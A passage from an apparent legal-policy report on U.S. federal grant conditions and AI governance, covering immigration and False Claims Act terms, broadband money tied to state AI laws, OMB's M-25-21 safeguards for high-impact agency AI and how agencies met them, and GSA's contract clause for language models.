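Immigration conditions returned in 2025 on a much larger scale. In the suit over transport money, Chief Judge John McConnell of the federal court in Rhode Island held that the executive branch could not use "all federal transportation funding" to compel help with immigration enforcement (*Memorandum and Order*, McConnell, 4 November 2025). A statement from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures final ruling blocking illegal conditioning of transportation grant* (2025), quotes his finding that officials had "blatantly overstepped their statutory authority". The government filed a notice of appeal but never pursued it, according to the construction magazine ENR, so the ruling stands.

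Another Rhode Island ruling struck down similar terms on disaster and counter-terrorism grants from the Department of Homeland Security. The department argued that immigration terms suited grants meant to prevent terrorism. According to the Maine Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Aaron M. Frey Announces Court Order Protecting Billions*, the court found that the department had made no serious attempt to justify the terms with facts, had not considered public safety, and had worded the terms so vaguely that states could hardly comply. Officials then put the terms into new grant documents anyway, in case they won on appeal. The judge accused them of bullying the states, according to the Associated Press' *Judge accuses Homeland Security of bullying states into accepting conditions*.

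In July 2025 the Justice Department attached immigration terms to its own grants for victims of crime, which pay for services such as emergency shelter and forensic examinations after sexual assaults. States sued in August, and by October the department had agreed to drop the terms. It attached them to other grants for victims in May 2026, so the states widened their suit that August to include Byrne grants and other Justice Department money, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New Jersey v. United States Department of Justice*. The clearinghouse's *State of New York v. United States Department of Justice* describes a separate suit against a term that bars states from spending Byrne and other grants on legal services for immigrants.

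On 4 November 2026 McConnell ruled for the states in the wider case and permanently blocked the immigration terms. New Jersey, which helped lead the case, had been allocated about $4.2 million in Byrne money for 2025 and $2.7 million for a related crisis programme, according to Knapp's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement* (2026). The ruling protects only the states that sued and the District of Columbia. The government still has time to appeal, although *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit to protect crime-fighting grants* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the ruling a final win.

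Sums like New Jersey's are far too small to raise the coercion problem from the Medicaid case. The states won anyway, because a condition imposed without authority is invalid whatever the size of the grant. The delay itself penalized the states, since in late August 2026 the department still had not issued some of their awards for the 2025 financial year.

Agencies can also pressure recipients by ending grants early. Federal grant rules allow an agency to terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and those priorities can change with an election. In July 2026 a judge blocked the White House budget office from cutting states' grants retroactively (Rowe 2026, *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states*). If the government had won, it could have punished a recipient for refusing an unauthorised condition without writing the condition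 down.

### Certification under the False Claims Act

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make each grant recipient certify that it ran no diversity programmes that broke federal anti-discrimination law, and agree that its compliance with that law was "material" to the government's decision to pay. The second promise matters because under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that covers grants as well as contracts, a recipient that knowingly hides a breach can be liable only if the breach was material. Materiality is often the most contested issue in these cases, and a recipient that signed the term would have conceded much of it in advance.

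The method avoids nearly every obstacle that Congress built into Title VI.

| | Ending a grant under Title VI | Suing under the False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | The agency that made the grant | The Justice Department, or a private person on the government's behalf |
| Required first | Notice, an attempt at agreement, a hearing, a report to Congress and 30 days' wait | None of these steps |
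| What the accuser must prove | Discrimination in the funded programme | A knowing falsehood that was material to payment |
| What the recipient can lose | Money for the programme at fault | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |

Private people who sue under the False Claims Act receive a share of what the government recovers, so an employee has a financial reason to come forward. In May 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, announced a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative in a memorandum that "strongly encourages" such suits. These suits can target cities and private organisations, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private people cannot use the act to sue a state.

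Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies challenged the certification, along with other new terms on housing and transport grants. On 25 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit sided with them on most points in *County of King v. Turner*. Judge Margaret McKeown's majority opinion accepted that an agency may require grant recipients to promise to obey Title VI in the programmes it funds. But the housing and transport departments' certification covered "any programs" a local government ran, and Title VI gave them no authority over programmes without federal money.

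The majority rejected the materiality term entirely. Title VI does not mention the False Claims Act, and that act defines "material" by what would tend to influence the government's decision, regardless of what an official has declared important. The government replied that the term was only a form of notice and would not lower the standard of proof. McKeown answered that having the recipient's signature would make materiality easier for the government to prove in court. Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented on this point, thought the majority had exaggerated the term's effect and was intruding on choices that belong to elected officials.

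The decision upheld a preliminary order, so it concerns what the local governments are likely to prove, and it binds only courts in the western states. A grant recipient that falsely certifies compliance with a valid condition can still be sued under the False Claims Act, but the plaintiff has to prove materiality in the ordinary way.

### What an agency could require of police AI

Suppose the Justice Department added a term to Byrne grants requiring police to test predictive software for accuracy and racial bias before using it. No federal law addresses such tests, so the department could not present the term as a reminder of existing law, which the Ninth Circuit would have allowed. Before December 2025, it could at least have based the bias testing on its own disparate-impact rules.

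Requiring grantees to list the software they bought with grant money would be much easier to defend. Under the Byrne statute, applicants must promise to report whatever data and records the attorney general "may reasonably require", which seems to cover such a list. If the department had required one each year since 2009, it could have answered Wyden's letter quickly.

To require the testing itself, the department would need to rely on more general statutory wording. The housing statute in *County of King* let officials set terms for running a homelessness programme in "an effective and efficient manner". The government used that clause to ban spending that promoted "gender ideology", abortion or illegal immigration. McKeown read the clause alongside the seven specific duties listed before it, such as monitoring progress and keeping proper accounts, and concluded that it covered only terms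 that help the programme achieve what Congress wanted. Such a clause would support a software testing requirement far better than it supported those bans, because a tool that sends officers to the wrong streets wastes the grant. On Bumatay's broader reading, the agency would need little argument to justify the requirement. But the Byrne statute has no identical clause, and outside the Second Circuit the department would face adverse decisions from four appeals courts.

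AI funding conditions would also need to define the recipient's duty clearly. The housing department had told recipients to check immigration status with a federal database or an "equivalent" that the government approved. Its lawyer conceded that whether a system qualified would probably depend on a later federal decision, and the Ninth Circuit, citing *Pennhurst*, held the duty too undefined to be a valid condition. Because testing methods change quickly, AI agencies will be tempted to require "the current approved standard" without specifying one. They would be safer naming a published test and updating it for each new round of grants.

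The department would also have to set the term before awarding the grant. The local governments in *County of King* had already received or been promised their grants when the new terms were imposed, and some had spent millions of dollars. The term would also have to stay within the funded programme, so a Byrne grant could probably not carry testing rules for a city's benefits software or its schools. Finally, the department would need to record why police software needs testing. It would have better evidence for this, including the Los Angeles audit, than Homeland Security had for its immigration terms.

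A president might use an executive order to impose AI conditions on grants. Some of the housing agreements stated that "all current executive orders" governed the use of the money. Such a clause would automatically make any future order on AI a grant condition, though the condition would last only as long as the order. The Ninth Circuit left the clause blocked because the government had not properly defended it, so its legality is still undecided.

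Even a condition with weak legal authority can bind recipients for years if they do not sue. McConnell's orders protect the states that sued before him, while others remain bound by the conditions they signed. An AI testing condition imposed this way would probably hold for police departments willing to test, but those most opposed to testing would have the strongest reason to sue to escape it. Congress could prevent that by adding a testing requirement to the Byrne statute.

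## Broadband grants and state AI laws

The federal government can also use a funding condition to remove AI rules. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold part of about $21 billion in unspent broadband money from states whose AI laws the department judged "onerous". That condition would have to pass the same legal tests as one requiring states to regulate AI.

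### How $21 billion was left over

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. The statute, *Grants for broadband deployment* in the U.S. Code, divides the money by formula. Each state gets at least $100 million, and a tenth of the total goes to places that are expensive to reach. A state with 2 percent of the country's unserved homes and businesses then gets 2 percent of the rest.

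A state must submit a spending plan to draw on its share. NTIA must decide whether the plan fits one of six permitted uses, serves the public interest and advances the law's purposes. Three of the uses involve building or connecting networks. The other three are mapping and planning, helping people get online (for instance with affordable devices), and anything else NTIA finds necessary for the programme's goals.

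In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the grant rules, which freed the $21 billion. According to McGrail, the agency dropped the Biden administration's preference for fibre-optic cable, along with labour and climate requirements, and let satellite and fixed wireless companies compete. It also voided the final plans it had approved for Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, made every state choose its providers again, and withdrew approval for spending on things like digital literacy classes.

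The redesign was itself legally doubtful. Five days after Trump signed the AI order, the Government Accountability Office found that NTIA should have submitted the June notice to Congress before it could take effect, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025).

### The order and its argument

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, required the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The list had to include any laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. By the same date, the department's NTIA had to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for the money not used to build networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order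 claims that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results.

Another clause directs all federal agencies to consider similar terms for their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The order also directs officials drafting a national AI statute not to preempt state laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The funding clauses do not repeat those exceptions, so a state could in principle lose broadband money for requiring its own agencies to test their AI software.

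The administration links broadband to AI by arguing that people pay for fast connections to use applications that need them, including AI. By this reasoning, if state laws hold AI applications back, fewer people will want the service, and a rural network built with federal money may struggle to cover its costs.

The first part of this argument is reasonable. But few rural households would cancel their internet service because an AI company had to publish a safety report. Withholding the money could also reduce demand for broadband, since the money might otherwise buy devices and training for people who are not yet online.

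### Whether the statute allows the condition

The main published critique of the order's broadband clause is by McGrail, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that has backed state AI legislation. McGrail also advised the deputy commerce secretary under Biden. Readers have reason to be cautious given this background, but most of the argument rests on statutory wording that they can check.

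The order relies on NTIA's power to decide whether a plan is in the public interest and advances the law's purposes. The statute applies those tests to "the use of funds proposed", and a plan to buy laptops for low-income families is the same use of funds whether or not the state regulates chatbots. If a state fails to use its full share, NTIA must pass the remainder to other states under the formula. That rule would mean little if NTIA could exclude states for reasons of its own. McGrail adds that the demand argument has no obvious limit, because NTIA could use it to punish states for restricting cryptocurrency too.

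The U.S. Code also lists grounds on which NTIA may take back money it has already awarded: poor performance, wasteful or fraudulent spending, and breach of the state's duties in distributing the money. The list is not exclusive, but none of these grounds resembles having an AI law.

The administration has not set out its legal case in detail. Its best defence is probably NTIA's discretion over the leftover money. NTIA has to approve every plan, and the statute lets it decide which additional uses are necessary. A defender could argue that if NTIA may refuse to fund a training scheme anywhere, it may refuse to fund one in a state whose other policies would undermine the benefit. This argument is stronger for the additional uses than for devices and mapping, which Congress listed itself.

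McGrail expects the states to win even if the wording is ambiguous. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations, so its use against a grant condition is less certain.

### Notice, relatedness and coercion

The clear-notice rule gives the states their best constitutional argument. NTIA could solve the timing problem by announcing the condition before states accepted the leftover money. But the condition must also have a basis in the statute, which never mentions AI. The word "onerous" is also vague. Colorado could learn from a published list whether the department objected to its law, but a legislature considering a new bill could only guess whether the department would object to it later.

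Relatedness is unlikely to decide a case. McGrail reasons that a judge who accepted the demand argument when interpreting the statute would probably accept it again on relatedness, and that a judge who rejected it would not need to reach the constitutional question.

The coercion argument is weak. West Virginia is among the states with the most to lose, and McGrail puts its share of the leftover money at about 2.8 percent of a $20.4 billion budget:

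0.028 × $20.4 billion ≈ $571 million

The Medicaid case put more than a tenth of most states' revenue at risk, which for West Virginia would be over $2 billion. The share at risk in the drinking-age case would be at most about $100 million. The amount West Virginia could lose here falls between the two, and it would lose the money only once, whereas Medicaid payments arrive every year.

California regulates AI more heavily than most states but had much less at stake for its size. Its utilities commission planned for up to $1.86 billion in broadband funding and was awarded $1.42 billion. If the order put only the remaining $440 million or so at risk, that was roughly 0.1 percent of a state budget of more than $300 billion.

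States may not have been counting on the money, so the threat of losing it may give them little reason to change their laws. When a draft of the order leaked in November 2025, observers widely expected that states would not be allowed to keep their leftover funds, according to Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations*.

### Limits on judicial review

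The states that challenged immigration terms on police grants could sue in Rhode Island, but the broadband statute sends every challenge to NTIA's decisions to one federal trial court in Washington, D.C. That court must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, which is close to the standard for overturning an arbitrator's award. The statute also exempts the programme from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. Read literally, these provisions would protect a decision that NTIA made honestly but had no authority to make.

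States could reply that a decision outside the statute is not a decision "under" it, so the restrictions do not apply. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of that kind of argument in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), but the challengers there had another way to get a court's review. Here the alternative would be nearly useless, because the court in Washington could consider only misconduct. Judges are also reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims. A court might therefore hear a state's claim about clear notice but not its claim about NTIA's statutory authority, even though both depend on almost the same reading of the text.

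### Missed deadlines in 2026

NTIA missed the March deadline for its notice on AI laws and delayed its general guidance on the leftover money. On 30 June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the AI notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Roth declined to prejudge the ongoing review, which suggests the department had not settled on a list of onerous laws either. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, objected that Congress had never made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

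On 3 September, NTIA announced that some of the $21 billion would pay to connect homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses, which the order had targeted, to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day it said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Almost nine months after Trump signed the order, NTIA had not yet offered states money for those uses, so no state could have refused it over AI.

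Withholding the money would also hurt the administration politically. Republican senators from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine pressed NTIA in March to spend more of it on construction, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska also wants some for farm technology.

It is harder to tell whether the threat alone changed any state's bills. A threat can discourage legislators before it takes effect, and a state would struggle to challenge a notice that NTIA had not issued. But a legislator who weakens an AI bill may be responding to industry lobbying or to the Justice Department task force that the same order created to sue states. Colorado postponed its AI law in August 2025, before the order existed. A fair test would compare similar bills in states with different amounts of grant money at stake. If the money mattered, legislators in West Virginia should have weakened or dropped AI bills more often than those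 in California.

### California and the net neutrality terms

NTIA moved faster on state net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. In November 2025 it added a term, known as Condition 50, to the main construction grants. A state that takes the money agrees not to enforce net neutrality rules against any company that receives part of the grant, or to regulate that company's broadband prices. The promise covers everything the company and its affiliates provide in the state, including service unrelated to the grant. In California it would last 14 years and cover laws the state has not yet passed, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026).

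Roth defended the exemption as a way to protect the federal investment, Broadband Breakfast reported (*Roth*). This argument is more direct than the one about AI, because price limits in a city can reduce the income a provider has for rural construction. Still, the statute requires funded providers to offer a low-cost plan and requires states to choose providers that can comply with state law. Both requirements are hard to reconcile with a ban on enforcing state price rules.

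The term is also unusually easy to enforce. Each state must copy the promise word for word into its contract with every provider. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a notice to these providers, calls it "an enforceable contractual right" and asks them to report any state that alters the wording. Most funding conditions depend on the agency to notice a breach, but here the companies that benefit from the promise have a reason to watch for breaches and can enforce it themselves. A condition requiring safe AI could work the same way. For example, Congress could require unemployment offices to include testing duties in their software contracts and let claimants enforce them.

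Providers have also tried to change the contracts. SpaceX asked states to monitor its performance less strictly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*, and the commerce secretary publicly rejected the idea.

California's $1.42 billion grant would connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Five national companies, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon, would receive about 69 percent of the money, so Condition 50 would protect many of the state's largest providers. Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, points out that California could no longer make Verizon offer a $20-a-month plan that an estimated 5.8 million households qualify for. The state would also have to stop enforcing a law against slowing firefighters' connections in an emergency, which it passed after Verizon slowed them during a 2018 wildfire. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026)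 reports an estimate by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. That is a campaigner's upper estimate, but the cost could be far lower and still exceed the grant.

Van Schewick urged the state to challenge the condition in court before accepting. California instead became the last state to accept the money, in a letter of 2 November 2026 that also disputed the terms. The CPUC wrote that it could not waive its legal duties or bind other state authorities, and that it would sign contracts with providers if and when the disagreements were resolved. NTIA answered the next day that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement", according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Two days later, the administration was still giving California's objections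 little weight, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026).

In van Schewick's view, the letter preserves California's legal arguments but does not change the award's terms. If the state enforces its net neutrality law against a funded provider, NTIA can call that a breach. If the state doesn't enforce the law in order to protect the grant, NTIA gets what it wanted without having to defend Condition 50 in court. Until the two sides settle the matter, the state may have no contracts under which to pay providers, and households will wait longer for a connection.

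## The 2026 deadline for high-impact AI in federal agencies

The White House can instruct federal agencies directly on how to use AI, without needing a grant or a lawsuit. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to put safeguards around their riskiest AI or stop using it.

### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

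The safeguards apply only to *high-impact AI*. OMB's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The label depends on how the AI is used, so the same face-matching software can be high-impact when an officer uses it to identify a suspect but not when an employee uses it to unlock a phone.

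The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume are high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, matching faces in law enforcement, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. A federal agency that bought the unemployment office's fraud-scoring software would therefore have to presume that its use is high-impact. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule the official, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision, and OMB receives the explanation only if it asks.

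National security systems fall outside the memorandum altogether, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards.

### The safeguards and the exemptions

An agency must do seven things for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model must test it from outside, for instance by submitting queries and studying the answers.
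2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in its performance.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
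6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

None of these sets a minimum accuracy. The memorandum tells agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but each agency judges how much risk is acceptable.

A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

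The public learns about agencies' AI uses mainly from the inventory that each agency publishes at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to post their inventories by 28 January 2026 and update them to show that they had met the April deadline. Agencies may withhold an entry on legal grounds, but not to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment. They have to report on safeguards only for uses labeled both "deployed" and "high-impact", so an agency that changes either label no longer has to report on that use's safeguards.

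### What survived from the 2024 memorandum

Much of this came from the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which M-25-21 replaced, had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. The Trump administration merged them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. M-25-21 kept the provisions on testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and waivers. It also kept the phrase "principal basis", which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already reading narrowly under the earlier memorandum, according to the legal website Just Security.

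EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) noted that the new version dropped an explicit duty to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. Impact assessments must still consider unlawful discrimination, but an agency can now write one without measuring error rates by race. The 2024 memorandum also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, since without that notice a person may not know there is anything to appeal.

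M-25-21 also removed the option of an extension. In 2024, OMB had given DHS extra time for five uses, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. Under the new memo, an agency that was running late had to get a waiver, switch the system off or miss the deadline.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. It found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department also took four others out of scope by retiring them or moving them back to "pre-deployment". The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. It listed one remaining high-impact use, a tool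 that removes personal information from records.

Some agencies' statements did not match their inventories. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, yet its inventory showed that the monitoring rules and independent review were unfinished. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process.

The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they came around the deadline and spared both agencies the work of complying.

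The departments of Justice, Homeland Security (DHS), Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. HHS (2025) had earlier published a compliance plan with a section on terminating noncompliant AI. DHS had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

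FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but presumably didn't need it, because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies had little reason to seek waivers, which require a written justification and a report to OMB, when changing a tool's label required less.

### Mobile Fortify

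Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, whose software searches government records and returns possible matches. DHS accepted that this use of AI was high-impact.

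ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, almost seven weeks after OMB issued the memorandum. Eight months later, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback as "in-progress". The one-year deadline arguably excused the delay, but any testing completed after that came too late to count as pre-deployment testing.

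In a letter that November, a coalition including EPIC (2025) had objected that the app had no privacy impact assessment of its own. Privacy officers had decided that existing documents for other systems were enough.

By 3 April 2026, ICE had to have the safeguards in place, hold a waiver for any that were missing, or stop using the app. DHS published nothing to show which of these ICE had done. In July, DHS posted an inventory dated 12 June, in which it listed the app as still deployed and claimed that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes pointed out that the entry gave no monitoring results and no accuracy rate. The entry therefore does not show whether ICE finished the work before the deadline or how often the app identifies the wrong person.

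ICE also states that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching software, which CBP runs. Under M-25-21, an agency without access to a model can test its outputs. ICE could photograph volunteers whose records are in the database, both in an office and on a dark street, and count the wrong matches. It could publish the error rate without revealing how the software works.

### Whether human review makes AI low-impact

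In January DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS usually exempted the 46 from the high-impact label on the grounds that the software only supported a person's decision.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that this misunderstands how people use software. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes much of the administration's agenda. One example is a system of surveillance towers whose AI detects people near the border and, according to DHS, "merely alerts" agents. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go and whom they stop.

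The argument is less conclusive for ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records for ICE. An officer can check an address against the original document, and DHS says officers review each lead. If they do, the software may be little more than a search aid. But Froude cites reporting that ICE uses the app to map potential deportation targets in an area, and checking one address does not show whom the software left out or why it included others.

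The text of M-25-21 supports the critics. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the output need only be "a" principal basis for a decision, so a decision can have more than one principal basis. DHS's reading lets agencies avoid the high-impact requirements in the same kind of way that employers can avoid New York City's hiring law.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, adopted a narrower reading of "high-impact". It advised agencies in a memorandum that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). This condition is demanding if agencies take it seriously, because a manager who reads only the AI's summaries of 300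 applicants would not meet it.

Agencies may not have the staff to meet the deadline. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work with minimal privileges and report back. An agency that works this way can no longer cite human review as its reason for skipping the safeguards.

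### Which responses an outsider can detect

Agencies responded to the deadline by repairing a system's safeguards, retiring the system, reclassifying it or publishing nothing. Some of these responses are much easier to see in the inventories than others.

| Response | Example | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Veterans Affairs' 90 uses | The agency's statement that it tests, monitors and trains | Test results, and whether the safeguards work |
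| Retirement | ICE's "Hurricane Score" | An entry marked as retired | The reason, and whether staff have really stopped |
| Reclassification | Energy's Copilot assistants | A changed label, if someone kept the earlier version | The reasoning, unless the agency publishes it |
| Silence | The Justice Department in April | A missing update | Whether the agency complied, stopped or carried on |

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes in DHS's July update. ICE retired a résumé-screening tool and Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants' risk of absconding since 2019. CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot" and also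 deleted its answers about safeguards. The Transportation Security Administration's "AskTSA" assistant disappeared from the inventory without explanation.

Reporters caught these changes by comparing two versions of the same file. A dated log of every change, with a reason for each, would let anyone spot them. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification whenever they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. However, OMB's reporting instructions explain only how to publish waivers.

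No comparison can reveal a use that an agency never listed. EconoTimes mentions an earlier audit in which DHS's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found 66 uses that officials had kept out of the public inventory without formal justification. The Government Accountability Office found in February 2026 that DHS's inventory contained the required information, but it checked whether the fields were complete, not whether the systems worked. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

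Inspectors general can find out more than the public because they can question staff and demand records. The Small Business Administration told the public that it had no high-impact AI. Its inspector general then found that the agency's inventory omitted a $300,000 pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers insisted that the pilot was not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), although fraud detection is on OMB's list of high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

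It is still unclear whether the Justice Department met the April deadline. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced that it did.

### Who can enforce the memorandum

OMB can demand an agency's records and press it to comply, but the memorandum sets no penalty for noncompliance. OMB does not appear to have publicly ordered any agency to switch off a system. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can investigate and recommend changes, and Congress can hold hearings or withhold money. Day-to-day enforcement falls to each agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI and can waive the safeguards.

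In September, a new internal directive at DHS gave the chief AI officer the added power to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so it should not override OMB's memorandum M-25-21. But the surveillance ban is DHS's own rule, and the memorandum contains no equivalent.

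A person whom Mobile Fortify misidentified could not sue for a breach of M-25-21, which states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Courts rarely let private people enforce such instructions. A claimant might use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that an agency acted arbitrarily by ignoring its own policy, but would have to challenge a specific, final decision. A suit over a missing inventory would have a stronger legal basis because a statute requires the inventories, but it would at most make the agency produce the inventory.

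The stronger claims come from other law. Idaho's Medicaid participants won because the state had denied them due process, and someone ICE detained after a false match could argue that the detention was unlawful. An inventory entry that listed every safeguard as "in-progress" after eight months of use would help show that ICE knew it had not finished testing the app. OMB could rewrite the memorandum before such a case reached trial, as it rewrote the 2024 version after barely a year.

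## Contract terms for AI: the federal purchasing clause and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OMB's memorandum tells agencies how to use AI, but it does not bind the companies that sell it to them, which owe the government only what the law or a contract requires. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, has had a standard contract clause for language models. The clause protects the government's data more than it protects the people affected by a model's answers. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove safeguards, demanding that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models.

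### Which products the clause covers

GSA's clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, AI agents, and document and productivity tools with a built-in language model. It does not apply if only the contractor's internal systems use the model.

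This definition excludes some of the government's riskiest AI, such as the face-matching software behind Mobile Fortify and conventional fraud-scoring systems, because neither is a language model. An agency that wants safety terms for those products has to write its own.

### Data, notice and subcontractors

Most of the clause concerns data. Hosting, support and security firms may see government data only as far as the contract requires. The clause also defines *government usage context* as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or hint at its nonpublic activities. For example, if an agency's lawyers suddenly asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about one company, the log alone could reveal an investigation.

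A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the government's contracting officer within 72 hours. That rule works only if the contractor notices the violation and admits it, and the clause does not appear to provide for a monitor.

The contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data. It must use its best efforts to vet them, and it must keep their attestations as proof. Many companies sell the government products built on another company's model and, as in *Landor*, a developer two steps down the chain owes the government nothing unless its own contract includes the duty.

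GSA narrowed this requirement after companies objected. In its June draft, a company's duties depended on its role, such as developer or operator. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews replied that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

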